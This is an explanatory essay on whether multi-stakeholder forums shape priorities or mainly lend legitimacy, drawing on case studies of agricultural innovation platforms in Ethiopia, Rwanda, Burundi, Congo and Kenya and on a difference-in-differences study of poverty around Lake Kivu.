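# Do multi-stakeholder forums set priorities or mainly confer legitimacy?

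## What is a multi-stakeholder forum, and how could we tell whether it sets priorities?

A multi-stakeholder forum is a standing or temporary body in which governments, companies, civil society organisations, researchers or affected people together discuss a shared problem or decide what to do about it. Such forums plan the use of forests, write labour and environmental standards for global supply chains, administer the internet's domain names and discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The organisation that calls a forum together, known as its convener, usually pays for the meetings, chooses whom to invite and writes the first agenda.

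Sarmiento Barletti and Larson (2021), in *Multi-stakeholder forums and the promise of more equitable and sustainable land*, describe these forums as a new version of the participatory methods that entered rural development about four decades earlier. Supporters expect a wider range of participants to make better decisions, and people who helped design a plan to carry it out more willingly. Critics reply that conveners often use forums to push through plans they already had. Sarmiento Barletti and Larson warn that powerful members may secure agreements that suit them, and that the participation of weaker members then gives those agreements legitimacy.

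### Forums, bodies of states, trade associations and consultations

The international relations scholars Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, offer a strict definition. They sort participants into four classes (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society) and require at least two of them, which allows eleven combinations. A conference of states or an association of firms doesn't qualify, however many members take part, because it contains only one class. They also require that the participants govern something they regard as a public matter, and that rules of procedure spread authority among them.

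Sarmiento Barletti and Larson use a looser definition. They count any purposely organised process in which stakeholders meet for dialogue, decision-making or implementation, so a body that only holds discussions still qualifies. This definition works better for a question about influence because it leaves open whether the members have any authority, while the stricter definition already contains part of the answer.

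A multi-stakeholder forum differs from a public consultation, in which a government or agency publishes a draft, collects separate replies, and decides alone. Forum participants meet and respond to one another, so a farmer's objection can change what a trader proposes.

Real bodies mix these forms. When the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, wrote its convention on AI and human rights, outside groups could submit written comments and attend plenary sessions, but only the states negotiated the text, according to *Opening Multilateralism* (2025) by the digital-policy organisation Global Partners Digital. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) adds that the states held the most sensitive stage behind closed doors at the request of the United States. This was a body of states with a consultation attached, and the label "multi-stakeholder"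 would hide that. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* argues more generally that a yes-or-no label is too crude and that processes with little openness have adopted it.

In agriculture, multi-stakeholder forums usually take the form of innovation platforms. *Do Mature Innovation Platforms Make a Difference in Agricultural Research for Development?* (Schut, Cadilhon and colleagues, 2016) describes an innovation platform as a group of people or organisations with different backgrounds and interests, such as farmers, government advisers, researchers, traders, charities and donors. Together they define, analyse and rank farming problems, then design and try out solutions, which may be a better seed or machine, or a new market arrangement or policy. Platforms are meant to give farmers a share in the diagnosis, so that research follows their demand instead of starting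 with a product that needs users. Schut and colleagues warn that the institutions around a platform can pull it back to "business as usual", in which scientists develop and test a technology and then hand it to farmers.

### Agendas, priorities, advice and decisions

Suppose a research institute has money to distribute improved maize seed and sets up a forum in a dry district where farmers care most about water. The forum's members could influence the result at several points, but having influence at one does not mean they have it at another.

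Agenda-setting means deciding which problems and options the forum considers. If the institute offers only a choice between two kinds of seed, the farmers can vote freely but cannot choose a well. Priority-setting means ranking problems or options in a way that then directs money, rules or effort. Advice is a recommendation that its recipient may ignore, whereas ignoring a binding output has legal, commercial or contractual consequences for members or others.

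Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, explained why studying votes alone misleads. Powerful people can confine decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, institutions and procedures, which they called "nondecision-making". An observer who attends only the vote on seed sees a fair contest and misses that water was kept off the agenda. In a legislative example from Dür (2008), *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, a researcher sees a European Commission proposal pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect, when they may have shaped the proposal before the Commission approved it.

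The same separation helps with AI bodies. An informal group of experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and academia drafted an input document for the 2019 AI recommendation of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Intergovernmental committees then reworked and adopted it. Natorski found a similar sequence at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, where an expert group wrote the preliminary draft of an AI ethics recommendation and member states negotiated the final one. He concludes that states keep the decisive say from agenda-setting to implementation. His evidence is strong for binding decisions but weaker for the agenda, since whoever writes the first draft can settle many questions that later negotiators never reopen. Only a comparison of drafts would show how much of the experts' text survived.

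Attendance is poor evidence of influence. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) distinguishes between who receives an invitation and who can contribute to shaping agreements. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026) draws on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 distinction between token participation and forms that let affected groups influence decisions. For example, according to Global Partners Digital, the negotiations on the UN Cybercrime Convention admitted more than 200 civil society groups, academics and companies as observers, but these observers had few chances to affect the substance.

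### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to decide, or that its decisions deserve acceptance. Gombert and Ruehle (2024), in *Beyond Black and White*, call this sense descriptive, since it depends on what people think. Philosophers more often use a normative sense, in which a body is legitimate if it meets a justified standard, whatever anyone believes about it. A researcher therefore measures a forum's descriptive legitimacy for openness by asking people, in a survey or an experiment, whether it seems open to them, and judges the forum normatively by checking what it publishes.

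The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, distinguished two grounds of legitimacy, starting from Abraham Lincoln's phrases about government by the people and for the people. A decision has input legitimacy when people should obey it because it expresses their own preferences, and output legitimacy when they should obey it because it serves their common interest and solves problems they could not solve alone. Scharpf was writing about democratic states. Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, applied the distinction to forums in which companies and civil society groups write voluntary rules. They assess input legitimacy by inclusion, fair procedure, an orientation towards consensus, and transparency. For output legitimacy, they ask how many of the relevant actors the rules cover,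 whether the rules address the problem, and whether anyone enforces them. Gombert and Ruehle object that this scheme does not consistently separate what people believe about a forum from what is true of it.

Scharpf's concept of input legitimacy requires a decision to originate in the participants' preferences, though people often shorten it to "who took part". A forum whose conclusion is fixed in advance fails this standard even if its participants are perfectly balanced, although it may look to outsiders as if it passes.

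Input and output legitimacy can also be at odds. Scharpf noted that where preferences conflict, the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution. In *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues attribute this tension to membership, since wide representation brings in organisations with very different interests. A convener who invites everyone may end up with a statement that everyone can accept because it contains no commitments.

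### The before-and-after comparison

To find out whether a forum sets priorities, an investigator needs four records:

- the members' priorities before the forum met;
- the convener's first agenda;
- the forum's output;
- what somebody later funded, enacted or did.

Researchers have made part of this comparison for innovation platforms in Ethiopia, where they could set farmers' stated priorities beside the platforms' choices.

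The logic comes from research on lobbying. Dür takes influence to be a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. One way to look for it is to measure whether a decision moved towards the actor. In a study of 15 European legislative proposals that Dür reviews, Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz took the distance between an interest group's ideal position and a ministry's initial position, and compared it with the distance between the group's ideal and the final national position. For a forum the equivalent is

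shift = |*m* − *a*| − |*m* − *o*|

where *m* is what the members wanted beforehand, *a* is the convener's first agenda and *o* is the output. A positive shift means that the output moved towards the members.

In the invented maize district, suppose the farmers want 60% of the budget spent on water, the institute's first agenda gives water 10%, and the platform agrees on 40%. The gap between the farmers' preference and the water budget falls from 50 percentage points to 20, a shift of 30. If the institute then spends the money as agreed, the pattern is priority-setting, because both the agreed budget and the spending moved from the institute's plan toward what the farmers wanted. If the platform instead approves 10% for water and the institute distributes seed as planned, the shift is zero and the pattern is endorsement of an existing plan.

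A shift alone does not prove that the forum caused it, because a drought or a new minister might have moved the budget anyway. The forum's effect is especially hard to judge when members are powerful, because they may get what they want with or without a meeting. *Structural lobbying power?*, a 2026 survey study of interest group leaders in eight European polities, found that larger organisations reported more success in attaining their goals even when they lobbied little. A forum's output may therefore match a large company's wishes for reasons unrelated to the company's seat in the forum.

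Investigators therefore also need to use minutes, successive drafts and interviews to trace how participants' wishes led to the result, or failed to. Dür calls this process-tracing. He expects it to understate influence, because evidence of private conversations is often missing, while comparing wishes with outcomes tends to overstate it. Combining the methods may correct both errors. Asking participants who had influence works less well. In European trade policy, for example, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's power. People also misremember their past preferences or misreport them for strategic reasons, so a ranking that farmers gave before the first meeting is more reliable than one they recall afterwards.

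Counting the clauses a member won can also mislead, because the member may have cared about only one clause and won it, or may have won none but prevented a worse outcome.

The comparison can also miss influence that takes effect before the first agenda is written. Dür's example is European farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform. Similarly, a convener who expects farmers to walk out over seed may put water on the first agenda instead, and the output will then match that agenda exactly. An investigator who ignored the farmers' earlier ranking or the convener's internal drafts would take this for endorsement.

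### Influence and legitimacy together

Setting priorities concerns what changed, while conferring legitimacy concerns what people believe, so a forum can rate high or low on each independently.

| | People accept the forum's right to decide | People doubt or reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Members changed the priorities** | The institute moves money to water, and the district regards the plan as its own | The institute moves money to water, but herders whom nobody invited dispute the plan |
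| **Members changed little** | The institute distributes seed as planned, with the district's apparent blessing | The institute distributes seed as planned, and farmers dismiss the platform as theatre |

The critics' charge applies to the lower left cell, where the convener gains acceptance and gives up nothing. A forum in the upper left cell also confers legitimacy, possibly because it changed the plan. We therefore can't tell which of these two cells a forum belongs in just from evidence that people trust it more after taking part. We also need the four records. Acceptance also varies with the audience, and donors may admire a forum that farmers ignore.

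A unanimous vote can hide differences in what members wanted. If every member of the maize platform votes for seed, they may all have wanted seed from the start, or the farmers may have wanted water and kept quiet, and the minutes would look the same. Power asymmetry, a lasting difference between members in money, authority, information or ability to walk away, gives the weaker ones a reason to stay silent. A farmer who hopes for free seed has little to gain by opposing the institute that hands it out. Only the earlier ranking can distinguish the two cases. If members and convener already shared a view beforehand, the comparison cannot show who influenced whom.

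A changed text may not change behaviour. For *Organizing for transformation?*, Sarmiento Barletti, Larson and Heise Vigil (2021) interviewed 45 organisers of 13 forums on land and forest use in Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Peru. Most of the forums brought people together to implement the organisers' ideas. But the organisers were often working against the land-use interests of more powerful actors in their regions, and their forums were short of money and produced outcomes with no real impact. A forum can fail to set priorities even when its organiser sincerely wants change. Gombert and Ruehle describe the corporate counterpart, in which a company appears legitimate because it has joined an initiative but continues the practices the initiative exists to stop.

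The fourth record guards against this mistake. Suppose that the maize platform's plan gives water its 40%, everyone signs, and a year later the institute's accounts show that only 15% was spent on water. The farmers moved the budget by 30 points if we measure by the plan, but by only five if we measure by spending.

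## Whose priorities did agricultural innovation platforms adopt?

The nearest real counterpart to the invented maize district is in the Ethiopian highlands. In 2011 the Nile Basin Development Challenge, a research project, set up innovation platforms in the districts of Diga and Jeldu, in the Oromiya region, and Fogera, in Amhara. Farmers, officials and researchers were to plan together how to keep soil and rainwater on the land. Ethiopia had invested heavily in such work for four decades, with patchy results. The project's baseline research had found that district officials planned mainly to meet targets set from above, such as a number of trees or a length of earth bank, and felt more answerable to their superiors than to local people.

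*Innovation Platforms to Enhance Participation in Rainwater Management* (Tucker, Cullen and colleagues, 2014) reports which problems farmers ranked highest, what each platform chose and what happened in the fields, which is most of the information needed for the before-and-after comparison. It draws on minutes, interviews, focus groups and the researchers' own observation of meetings. Some of the researchers worked for the International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI), which helped to establish the platforms, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project.

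### What the communities ranked and what the platforms chose

Project staff explained their aims at the first platform meetings and presented the baseline research at the second. By then they could see that the members meant to represent farmers did not represent most of them. Platform members resisted discussing this, so the researchers went directly to the communities. In each district they visited three kebeles (the smallest unit of Ethiopian local government), one upstream, one midstream and one downstream, and asked residents to rank their problems with land and water. They left platform members out of these sessions to get franker answers, and took the results to the third platform meeting.

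| | Diga | Jeldu | Fogera |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem ranked first (upstream, midstream, downstream)** | Monkeys; termites; termites | Soil erosion; crop disease; deforestation | Soil erosion and deforestation; gullies; flooding and water stress |
| **Issue the platform took up** | Soil erosion | Soil erosion | Unrestricted grazing |
| **Communities' rank for that issue** | Outside the top four; 2nd; 4th | 1st; 3rd; 2nd | Absent from all three lists |
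| **Communities' rank for fodder shortage** | Absent from all three lists | 3rd; 4th; 4th | Absent from all three lists |
| **What the platform then did** | Planted fodder | Planted fodder | Planted fodder and closed land to grazing |

In Diga, termites ranked as the top priority in two kebeles and second in the third. The government representatives on the platform, as a group, nevertheless chose soil erosion. Tucker and colleagues suggest this may be because work on erosion counted towards conservation targets that central government had set for these officials, but they cite no official who confirmed it.

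There is a case for the officials' choice. Farmers tended to rank problems highest when they hurt immediately and needed outside help, and to rank slower causes lower. Monkeys, for example, raided the crops partly because people had cleared the forest. An official could argue that erosion does more lasting damage than termites. That argument appeals to what Scharpf calls output legitimacy and might be correct, but the priority was still not the farmers' own.

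In Fogera, the community adopted a priority that the platform had already chosen. Officials wanted to stop livestock from grazing freely because roaming animals break down the earth banks that hold soil in place. None of the three kebeles had ranked this as a problem. Facilitators then told residents, who had never attended a platform meeting, that the platform had selected unrestricted grazing for action. The residents raised several difficulties with restricting it, but then added it to their own priorities, alongside soil conservation and water stress. A comparison of the final lists alone would show the community and the platform in agreement, but not that the platform chose first.

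They still disagreed about how quickly to confine animals, which officials wanted to do at once and farmers wanted to do gradually. The platform picked a communal pasture as its first site, and the members who proposed it did not understand how many uses the land had. Households held weddings and funerals there, and kept their animals there during the growing season to protect the crops from trampling. Poor women collected dung to burn or sell, and landless young men hoped to farm a piece of the land. Farmers planted the fodder but pulled it up shortly afterwards. They had told the researchers about their worries, including that the government would give the planted land to local youth, but had not told the officials on the platform. The project moved to another site, where a trusted extension worker (a government adviser to farmers) persuaded farmers to take part. Farmers had changed the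 platform's plan by pulling up the fodder, after the meetings had failed to bring out their objections.

Jeldu looks like the best match. All three kebeles ranked fodder shortage as a problem and put soil erosion in their top three. But the government was running a land management campaign in the district, and residents had recently received training in it. Tucker and colleagues therefore doubt that the ranking shows what farmers cared about most, though they say erosion there was obviously serious. Project staff also thought Jeldu's farmers might be reluctant to contradict the government. The match therefore doesn't show whether farmers already shared this priority or had learned it from officials.

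Researchers collected the rankings from small groups, after the platforms had begun to meet. In two of the districts, extension workers chose the participants using the researchers' criteria: 16 people in Jeldu and four from each kebele in Fogera. If these government employees favoured people who shared the official view, the gap in Fogera was wider than it appears in the rankings. The ranking sessions did include women, who were scarce on the platforms. In Diga, some men questioned whether women knew enough about natural resources, but when the two groups ranked the problems together, the men mostly accepted the women's order.

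### Who sat for the farmers

District officials handpicked the community representatives, always choosing either a kebele chairman or a "model farmer". Model farmers have a semi-official role in Ethiopia, where the local administration expects them to persuade their neighbours to support government programmes. These representatives were therefore likely to be in favour with the officials on the platform. The officials did not choose them to reflect the main differences within a community, such as those between households with and without livestock.

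Some of these representatives did not understand what the platform was for. Most farmers in the planting schemes did not know that anyone represented them, and assumed the fodder came from an ordinary government or charity project. Any approval they gave was for the fodder, since they could hardly accept the authority of a platform they had not heard of.

Tucker and colleagues partly blame the project. It placed the platforms at district level because water and soil move across whole watersheds, but district meetings suit officials better than farmers, and project staff gave little guidance on choosing representatives. Lema, Mulema and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation platforms for improved natural resource management and sustainable intensification*, describe the resulting platforms, which had up to 30 members, most from district government offices, and met three or four times a year at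 the district headquarters.

### The case for the fodder

The planting schemes were more of a compromise than the choice of issues suggests. Researchers wanted a measure that would serve both officials and farmers, and chose grasses and shrubs that bind the soil and feed animals. Officials could count the planting towards conservation, and farmers got something useful within a season or two. In Diga the scheme included chomo grass, which resists termites, so it addressed part of the problem farmers had ranked first.

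Feed was also scarcer than the rankings suggest. In the dry season, people in all three districts, often children, spent as long as four to six hours travelling with their animals to find pasture. The ranking sessions concentrated on land and water, which may explain why only the lists in Jeldu included fodder. Tucker and colleagues report that participating farmers in every district valued the planting. In Jeldu, neighbours who had held back asked to join after seeing others sell grass.

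Lema and colleagues describe the same history more favourably, though their account differs more in tone than in substance. They write that "constructive dialogues" led members to a consensus on soil erosion in Jeldu, land degradation in Diga and free grazing in Fogera. When ILRI interviewed 20 farmers in 2014, all had gained knowledge or skills, and 17 named fodder as the method that had worked best. But Lema and colleagues also acknowledge that ministries with their own targets dominated the platforms and overrode the community's interest, and that members took a year to agree on priorities because they wanted different things.

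These interviews cannot show that the platforms chose what farmers most wanted, because a farmer who was glad of free fodder might still have preferred help with termites. In Jeldu the platform also rewarded farmers who adopted the new methods, and Tucker and colleagues wonder how much of the enthusiasm was for the rewards. When they wrote, nobody had formally evaluated the platforms' effects. Some of the burdens fell on people with little say in the meetings. When animals are kept at home, someone, usually a woman, must cut and carry their feed. In Diga a small group of farmers helped write the rules for planted common land without involving their neighbours, who kept grazing cattle on it.

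Oddly, three districts with very different rankings all chose livestock feed. Tucker and colleagues state that the platforms decided independently, but suspect that the national land management campaign influenced them all. ILRI, the institute behind the platforms, may also have influenced the choice, because it specializes in livestock. It provided the seed money for the planting and trained the members who ran it. No published minute or draft shows that its staff steered the choice, but a platform that turns to livestock researchers for money and advice may well come to see its problems as feed problems.

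### The power cube

Cullen, Tucker and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of power dynamics within innovation platforms for natural resource management*, examined these three platforms with the "power cube", a scheme that the political sociologist John Gaventa devised for studying participation. The cube has three dimensions:

- **Spaces** are the settings in which people can take part. Officials decide alone in a closed space and ask others to join them in an invited one, while people create a claimed space for themselves.
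- **Levels** run from the local to the national and the global.
- **Forms** of power may be visible, hidden or internalised (Gaventa's own word for the last is "invisible").

The dimensions matter together because a gain in one may not change the others. A farmer who gets a seat at a district meeting has entered an invited space at the local level, but the targets that bind the officials there come from a closed space at the national level.

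The events in the three districts include a plausible example of each form of power. Visible power works through open decisions, as when Diga's government representatives chose soil erosion over termites. Hidden power, which Bachrach and Baratz had called nondecision-making, controls who takes part and which subjects come up. Officials used it when they filled the farmers' seats with chairmen and model farmers. Internalised power shapes what people believe or think it possible to want, so they do not press a different demand. The Jeldu farmers who ranked erosion highly after government training may be an example, though they may have reached that view by looking at their fields.

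The Fogera farmers kept quiet in front of officials, but they knew what they wanted and acted on it as soon as the officials had gone, so theirs is not a case of internalised power. As with the invented maize vote, a researcher who had only the minutes could not tell their silence from that of people who had stopped imagining an alternative. This is the main weakness of the third category as a research tool.

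Cullen and colleagues conclude that platforms may open decisions to more people for a short time, but that forms of power that are hard to see or challenge still influence the result significantly. Gaventa's cube alone describes power at a single moment, and in Fogera the order of events was crucial, because residents adopted the grazing issue after they heard that the platform had chosen it. *The SPA-cube framework* (2026) addresses this gap by combining the cube with a method for tracing power through time and an analysis of the reasoning and techniques governments use to rule. It was tested in a 36-month ethnographic study in Indonesia, where it helped explain how attempts to empower people can reinforce existing power structures.

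In *Platform, Participation, and Power*, Eidt and colleagues (2020) studied how dominant and minority stakeholders shape agricultural innovation in Yatta, a sub-county of Kenya. Their interviews give clearer evidence of the less visible forms of power. One interviewee said local representatives could pass on farmers' problems at a committee, but only if someone else convened it: "we only wait to be called." Another had urged visiting staff to let the community organise its own meetings, but the staff replied that they could not come unless the chief or assistant chiefs called one. Whoever controls when meetings are held can therefore keep a farmer's proposal from being considered without voting against it.

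A third passage comes close to describing internalised power. The interviewee explained that local people "just tend to keep quiet" instead of confronting their member of parliament because chiefs and administrators used to tell them not to criticise such figures, and that this habit remained after the constitution changed. These are individuals' views about their neighbours, who might say they keep quiet out of prudence.

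### Who attends and who decides

If district meetings favour officials, one remedy is to add platforms closer to the farmers. Africa RISING, a later research project in the Ethiopian highlands, did this between 2012 and 2016, with linked platforms at community, district and national level. *Do multilevel agricultural innovation platforms support inclusive innovation?* (2024) reconstructs the project's livestock work from minutes, attendance lists and interviews conducted in 2018, two years after the project stopped supporting the platforms. It rates the farmers' influence as high in the first step, when groups of 30 to 40 people in each community diagnosed their problems. They wanted to earn more from beef, dairy and sheep, and named four connected obstacles: poor feed, weak animal health services, a lack of breeding facilities and difficulty in selling.

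No farmers took part in the national meeting that then set the priorities. The meeting chose feed and forage for every site, and researchers from CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres that includes ILRI, received grants to test technical solutions. The choice partly reflected the farmers' request for better feed, but they had described feed as one part of a larger problem, and the meeting chose the part that researchers could most easily test in field trials. Farmers later said that better feed brought them little economic benefit without improved breeds and better veterinary and financial services.

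Attendance at the main events followed a similar pattern. Farmers made up 55% of participants at community platforms and 13% at district ones, so they were best represented where the fewest choices remained open. They also asked fewer questions at district meetings. Many farmers were interested in the project's plan to grow oats for fodder among the faba beans, but government officials stopped it because they expected lower yields to harm the state's food security programme. Farmers still preferred the platforms to earlier projects that had only delivered a technology, though one said, "We must start expressing what we want without fear."

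In *Compositional dynamics of multilevel innovation platforms in agricultural research for development*, Lamers, Schut and colleagues (2017) found much the same division of labour in Burundi, Rwanda and the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Between 2014 and 2015 they observed 125 events of Humidtropics, a CGIAR programme with community platforms and national or provincial ones above them. The programme began with workshops at which farmers, charities, firms, officials and researchers identified and ranked obstacles together. Researchers then took their plans to the community platforms, whose members could say which crop varieties they preferred and whether land was available. A small group, mostly researchers, completed the plans and budgets. Members of the Congolese provincial platform, many of them from poorly funded charities, felt that they had little say in what the programme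 tested.

The higher platforms did not always include the people who could remove higher-level obstacles either. Private firms seldom came. In Rwanda, national policymakers usually declined to attend, even though the programme was testing crop mixtures and national policy favoured growing a single crop per field. In the Congo, a representative of the provincial agriculture ministry took part, and the minister later visited the fields and gave farmers a modest sum for fertiliser and other supplies.

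Lamers and colleagues recommend bringing in each group when it has something to contribute and something to gain, rather than having everyone attend equally at every stage. For ministers and large buyers, this often means after the first trials have succeeded. This approach would spare people many pointless meetings. It does less for farmers, who attended the early discussion but were missing when a few researchers settled the budget.

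### Existing plans and new demands

Schut, Klerkx and colleagues (2015), in *Innovation Platforms*, compared the starting points that Humidtropics platforms had chosen with the work that researchers then carried out, and found that the two partly overlapped. Researchers did not act on some of the platforms' choices, and they did some work that the platforms had not chosen. Interviewees attributed the mismatch to existing project commitments, the conditions attached to funds, and the preferences of researchers and their organisations for certain subjects and regions.

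Schut and colleagues also report that programme staff presented activities that matched the donors' expectations as responses to the platforms' requests. Staff adjusted other demands to suit the programme or, in the worst cases, ignored them. This is very close to the critics' charge against multi-stakeholder forums, because staff used the platforms' name to support work that had originated elsewhere.

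Most of the people who ran the platforms did not intend this. Of 19 facilitators surveyed, 61% thought a platform's main purpose was to make the whole farming system better at generating and responding to change, and only 6% thought it was to spread technology. But they worked under annual deliverables and reporting rules that rewarded quick, visible results. A field trial of a known technique produces such results more reliably than an attempt to change land or credit policy.

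Schut and colleagues ask whether such platforms reinforce the older, technology-centred kind of research more than they challenge it, but consider it too early to tell. Their evidence comes from 20 events, six long interviews, the survey and programme documents. It shows clearly how a demand gets lost, but they do not count the lost demands, so the share of platform priorities that researchers acted on is unknown.

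### Where farmers did redirect a platform

Some platforms did get support for their own priorities. One Ugandan platform needed vegetable expertise that its members lacked, so it formed a partnership with a Tanzanian research organisation. In Burundi, the platform wanted work on livestock, which no existing project could provide. Humidtropics had created small funds for platforms to spend on their own priorities, and one of these paid for the livestock work. Researchers then asked the farmers which animals it should cover. However, national research institutes managed the money and, according to Lamers and colleagues, spent most of it themselves.

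The clearest case comes from Nyabihu, a district in northern Rwanda where potato farmers had no shared place to store their seed. Some of the farmers on the platform, with an extension officer and a member of the national research institute, asked the local authorities for an old public building. The authorities agreed, and the farmers renovated it and moved their seed in. The farmers then became interested in selling seed potatoes as a business. Around March 2015, platform members, including a local microfinance institution, worked out group loans for a purpose-built store. Borrowers would repay after the harvest instead of every month, and several farmers took out loans. In October, the researchers decided to help the platform become a cooperative, which had not been part of their research agenda.

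Conditions in Nyabihu were favourable. Its platform met researchers often to discuss the next steps, while platforms elsewhere did so less often once the trials were under way. The first request also took little to grant, and the authorities who could grant it were close by. The farmers seem to have added a priority to the programme without displacing anyone else's. Farmers in Diga would have had a harder task, because they would have had to displace the priorities of officials who had conservation targets to meet.

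## Did innovation platforms reduce poverty or spread new practices?

Farmers' incomes may or may not rise, whether or not a platform adopts their priorities. The potato store in Nyabihu shows that farmers redirected a platform, but not that anyone in the district became less poor. To measure the effect on poverty, researchers need to compare villages that have a platform with similar villages that don't.

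The Sub-Saharan Africa Challenge Programme set out to provide them. The Forum for Agricultural Research in Africa (FARA) started the programme in 2004 with CGIAR support. It created 36 platforms in eight countries, 12 in each of three regions: around Lake Kivu in Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo; in Nigeria and Niger; and in Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique. Its organisers wanted to test whether platforms helped farmers more than the usual government extension advice, and more than no intervention. Once a platform's members had agreed on a plan, some of them were to promote it in the villages. Unlike the platform in Jeldu, which rewarded farmers who adopted its methods, these platforms did not offer subsidised supplies, which could have raised incomes on their own.

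### The Lake Kivu villages

Pamuk, Bulte and colleagues (2014), in *Decentralised innovation systems and poverty reduction*, compared three groups of villages around Lake Kivu:

- 76 villages served by the region's 12 platforms;
- 85 villages that had received conventional extension projects in the preceding years;
- 85 control villages that had received neither.

Surveyors visited about ten households in each village in 2008 or 2009 and returned in 2010, when they reached 2,230 of the original 2,402 households.

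The programme put all the platform villages in 12 wards (administrative areas containing several villages) and drew both comparison groups from 12 other wards. If the groups had shared wards, farmers in a control village might have copied neighbours in a platform village, which would have hidden the platform's effect. But separating them made the groups less alike. At the first survey, 56% of people in the platform villages lived below the poverty line, against 52% in the extension villages and 43% in the controls. Comparing poverty rates in 2010 alone would therefore have been biased against the platforms.

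### Difference-in-differences

Pamuk and colleagues dealt with this by comparing changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that in the invented maize district poverty falls from 60% to 45% in villages with a platform, and from 50% to 47% in villages without one. Someone who looks only at the second survey sees a gap of two points. Someone who looks only at the platform villages sees a fall of 15 points, and may credit the platform with a good harvest that helped everybody. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second group's change from the first group's:

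(45 − 60) − (47 − 50) = −15 + 3 = −12

The estimated effect is a 12-percentage-point fall in poverty. This assumes that without a platform, poverty in the platform villages would have fallen by the same three points as elsewhere, which nobody can observe. If traders began visiting the platform villages that year for reasons unrelated to the platform, the estimate would wrongly include any resulting fall in poverty.

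Around Lake Kivu, 59% of platform villages had an all-weather road, compared with 45% of control villages. Pamuk and colleagues adjusted for this in a way that removes a constant difference in poverty between villages with and without roads. If poverty fell faster in villages with roads, though, the adjustment wouldn't remove that effect.

They also compared each village or household with its own earlier state, which removes the effect of any characteristics that don't change over time. This gave similar results. Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each estimate, are in brackets.

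| Estimated effect of a platform | Against control villages | Against conventional extension |
|---|---|---|
| **Poverty rate, difference-in-differences** | −18.3 points (6.5) | −13.0 points (6.9) |
| **Poverty rate, change within each village** | −17.1 points (7.6) | −14.3 points (8.1) |
| **Food score, difference-in-differences** | +0.8 (0.7) | +0.3 (0.6) |
| **Food score, change within each household** | +0.6 (0.7) | +0.2 (0.6) |

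The food score rates the nutritional value of what a household ate in the past 24 hours. It averaged about 13 at the first survey, and none of its changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The evidence that platforms reduced poverty relative to the control villages is fairly strong. The 95% range for the difference-in-differences estimate is a fall of about 6 to 31 points. The evidence that platforms reduced poverty more than extension did is weaker, since the 95% ranges for both estimates just include zero. Extension itself appears to have achieved little, but its projects had begun before the first survey, so the comparison misses any early gains. Pamuk and colleagues point out that this could bias the result either way, depending on whether a project's later years bring more benefit than its first ones.

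### Differences between platforms

The platforms behind this average had some very different results. The next table compares each platform's villages with all the control villages. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Platform | Poverty rate (points) | Food score |
|---|---|---|
| Bufundi | −44.7* | +2.7* |
| Mudende | −38.4* | −0.1 |
| Chahi | −30.2* | +3.5* |
| Kituva | −29.1* | +3.7* |
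| Gataraga | −20.5 | −0.3 |
| Rwerere | −9.6 | +1.5 |
| Bubare | −6.1 | −0.2 |
| Bweremana | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Remera | +9.3 | +3.8* |
| Rumangabo | +11.6 | −4.4* |
| Rubare | +39.2* | −5.8* |
| Kayonza | No earlier figure | −0.1 |

Among the 11 platforms with poverty figures, poverty fell clearly at four, rose clearly at one, and showed no clear change at six. If each platform counts equally, the average fall is about 10 points, well below the 17 or 18 in the main estimates. Food scores rose at four platforms and fell at two, which is why their average change is close to zero.

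The four successful platforms were spread across all three countries, so no single government or local culture accounts for their success. They started with high poverty rates, and Pamuk and colleagues interpret the declines as poorer places catching up. But the first survey may have happened to overstate poverty in some villages, in which case the second would probably give a lower figure there even if nobody's income had changed. Neither explanation fits Rubare and Rumangabo, which started with poverty rates of 57% and 66% and saw no fall.

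In a rough check, Pamuk and colleagues found that successful platforms tended to be in communities whose members already gave money voluntarily for shared activities or problems. The check covered only 12 platforms, so the finding is suggestive at most.

### How reliable the poverty figures are

In each village, the leader and other prominent people, such as schoolteachers, met and tried to agree on how many households lived on less than $1.25 per person a day. Nobody measured household incomes. If a village's leaders always overestimate by the same amount, the error cancels when the researchers subtract one survey from the other, but not if the platform changes how the leaders guess. Leaders who had worked with researchers for two years might report less poverty to avoid disappointing them, or more in the hope of attracting another project. Pamuk and colleagues raise both possibilities and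 cannot say which is more likely.

The food score came from households, and on average it hardly changed. In Mudende, poverty apparently fell by 38 points while people ate no better. Many households there may have been just under the poverty line, so a small gain lifted them over it. Families may also have spent extra money on things other than food. Still, the large fall in poverty appears in the leaders' estimates and not in what people ate, which is a reason to doubt its size.

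The uncertainty is probably also greater than the standard errors suggest. They are calculated as if each village were independent, but villages in the same ward share weather, markets and often a platform. The programme allocated platforms by ward, and there were only 12 wards in each group. Because of missing data, the within-village poverty estimate uses only 163 of the 244 resurveyed villages, though Pamuk and colleagues got similar results from simpler models that kept more villages.

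The platforms had existed for two years at most. Poverty fell by about 20 points in places first surveyed in 2008 and rose by about five in those first surveyed in 2009. This might mean that a platform takes up its members' time before it brings them any benefit, but the difference is only weakly significant, and Pamuk and colleagues advise taking it "with a pinch of salt". An external panel that reviewed the programme in 2010 thought three years too short to set up platforms and test them properly, and recommended at least two more years of research (Lynam, Harmsen and Sachdeva, *Report of the Second External Review of the Sub-Saharan Africa Challenge Program*, 2010).

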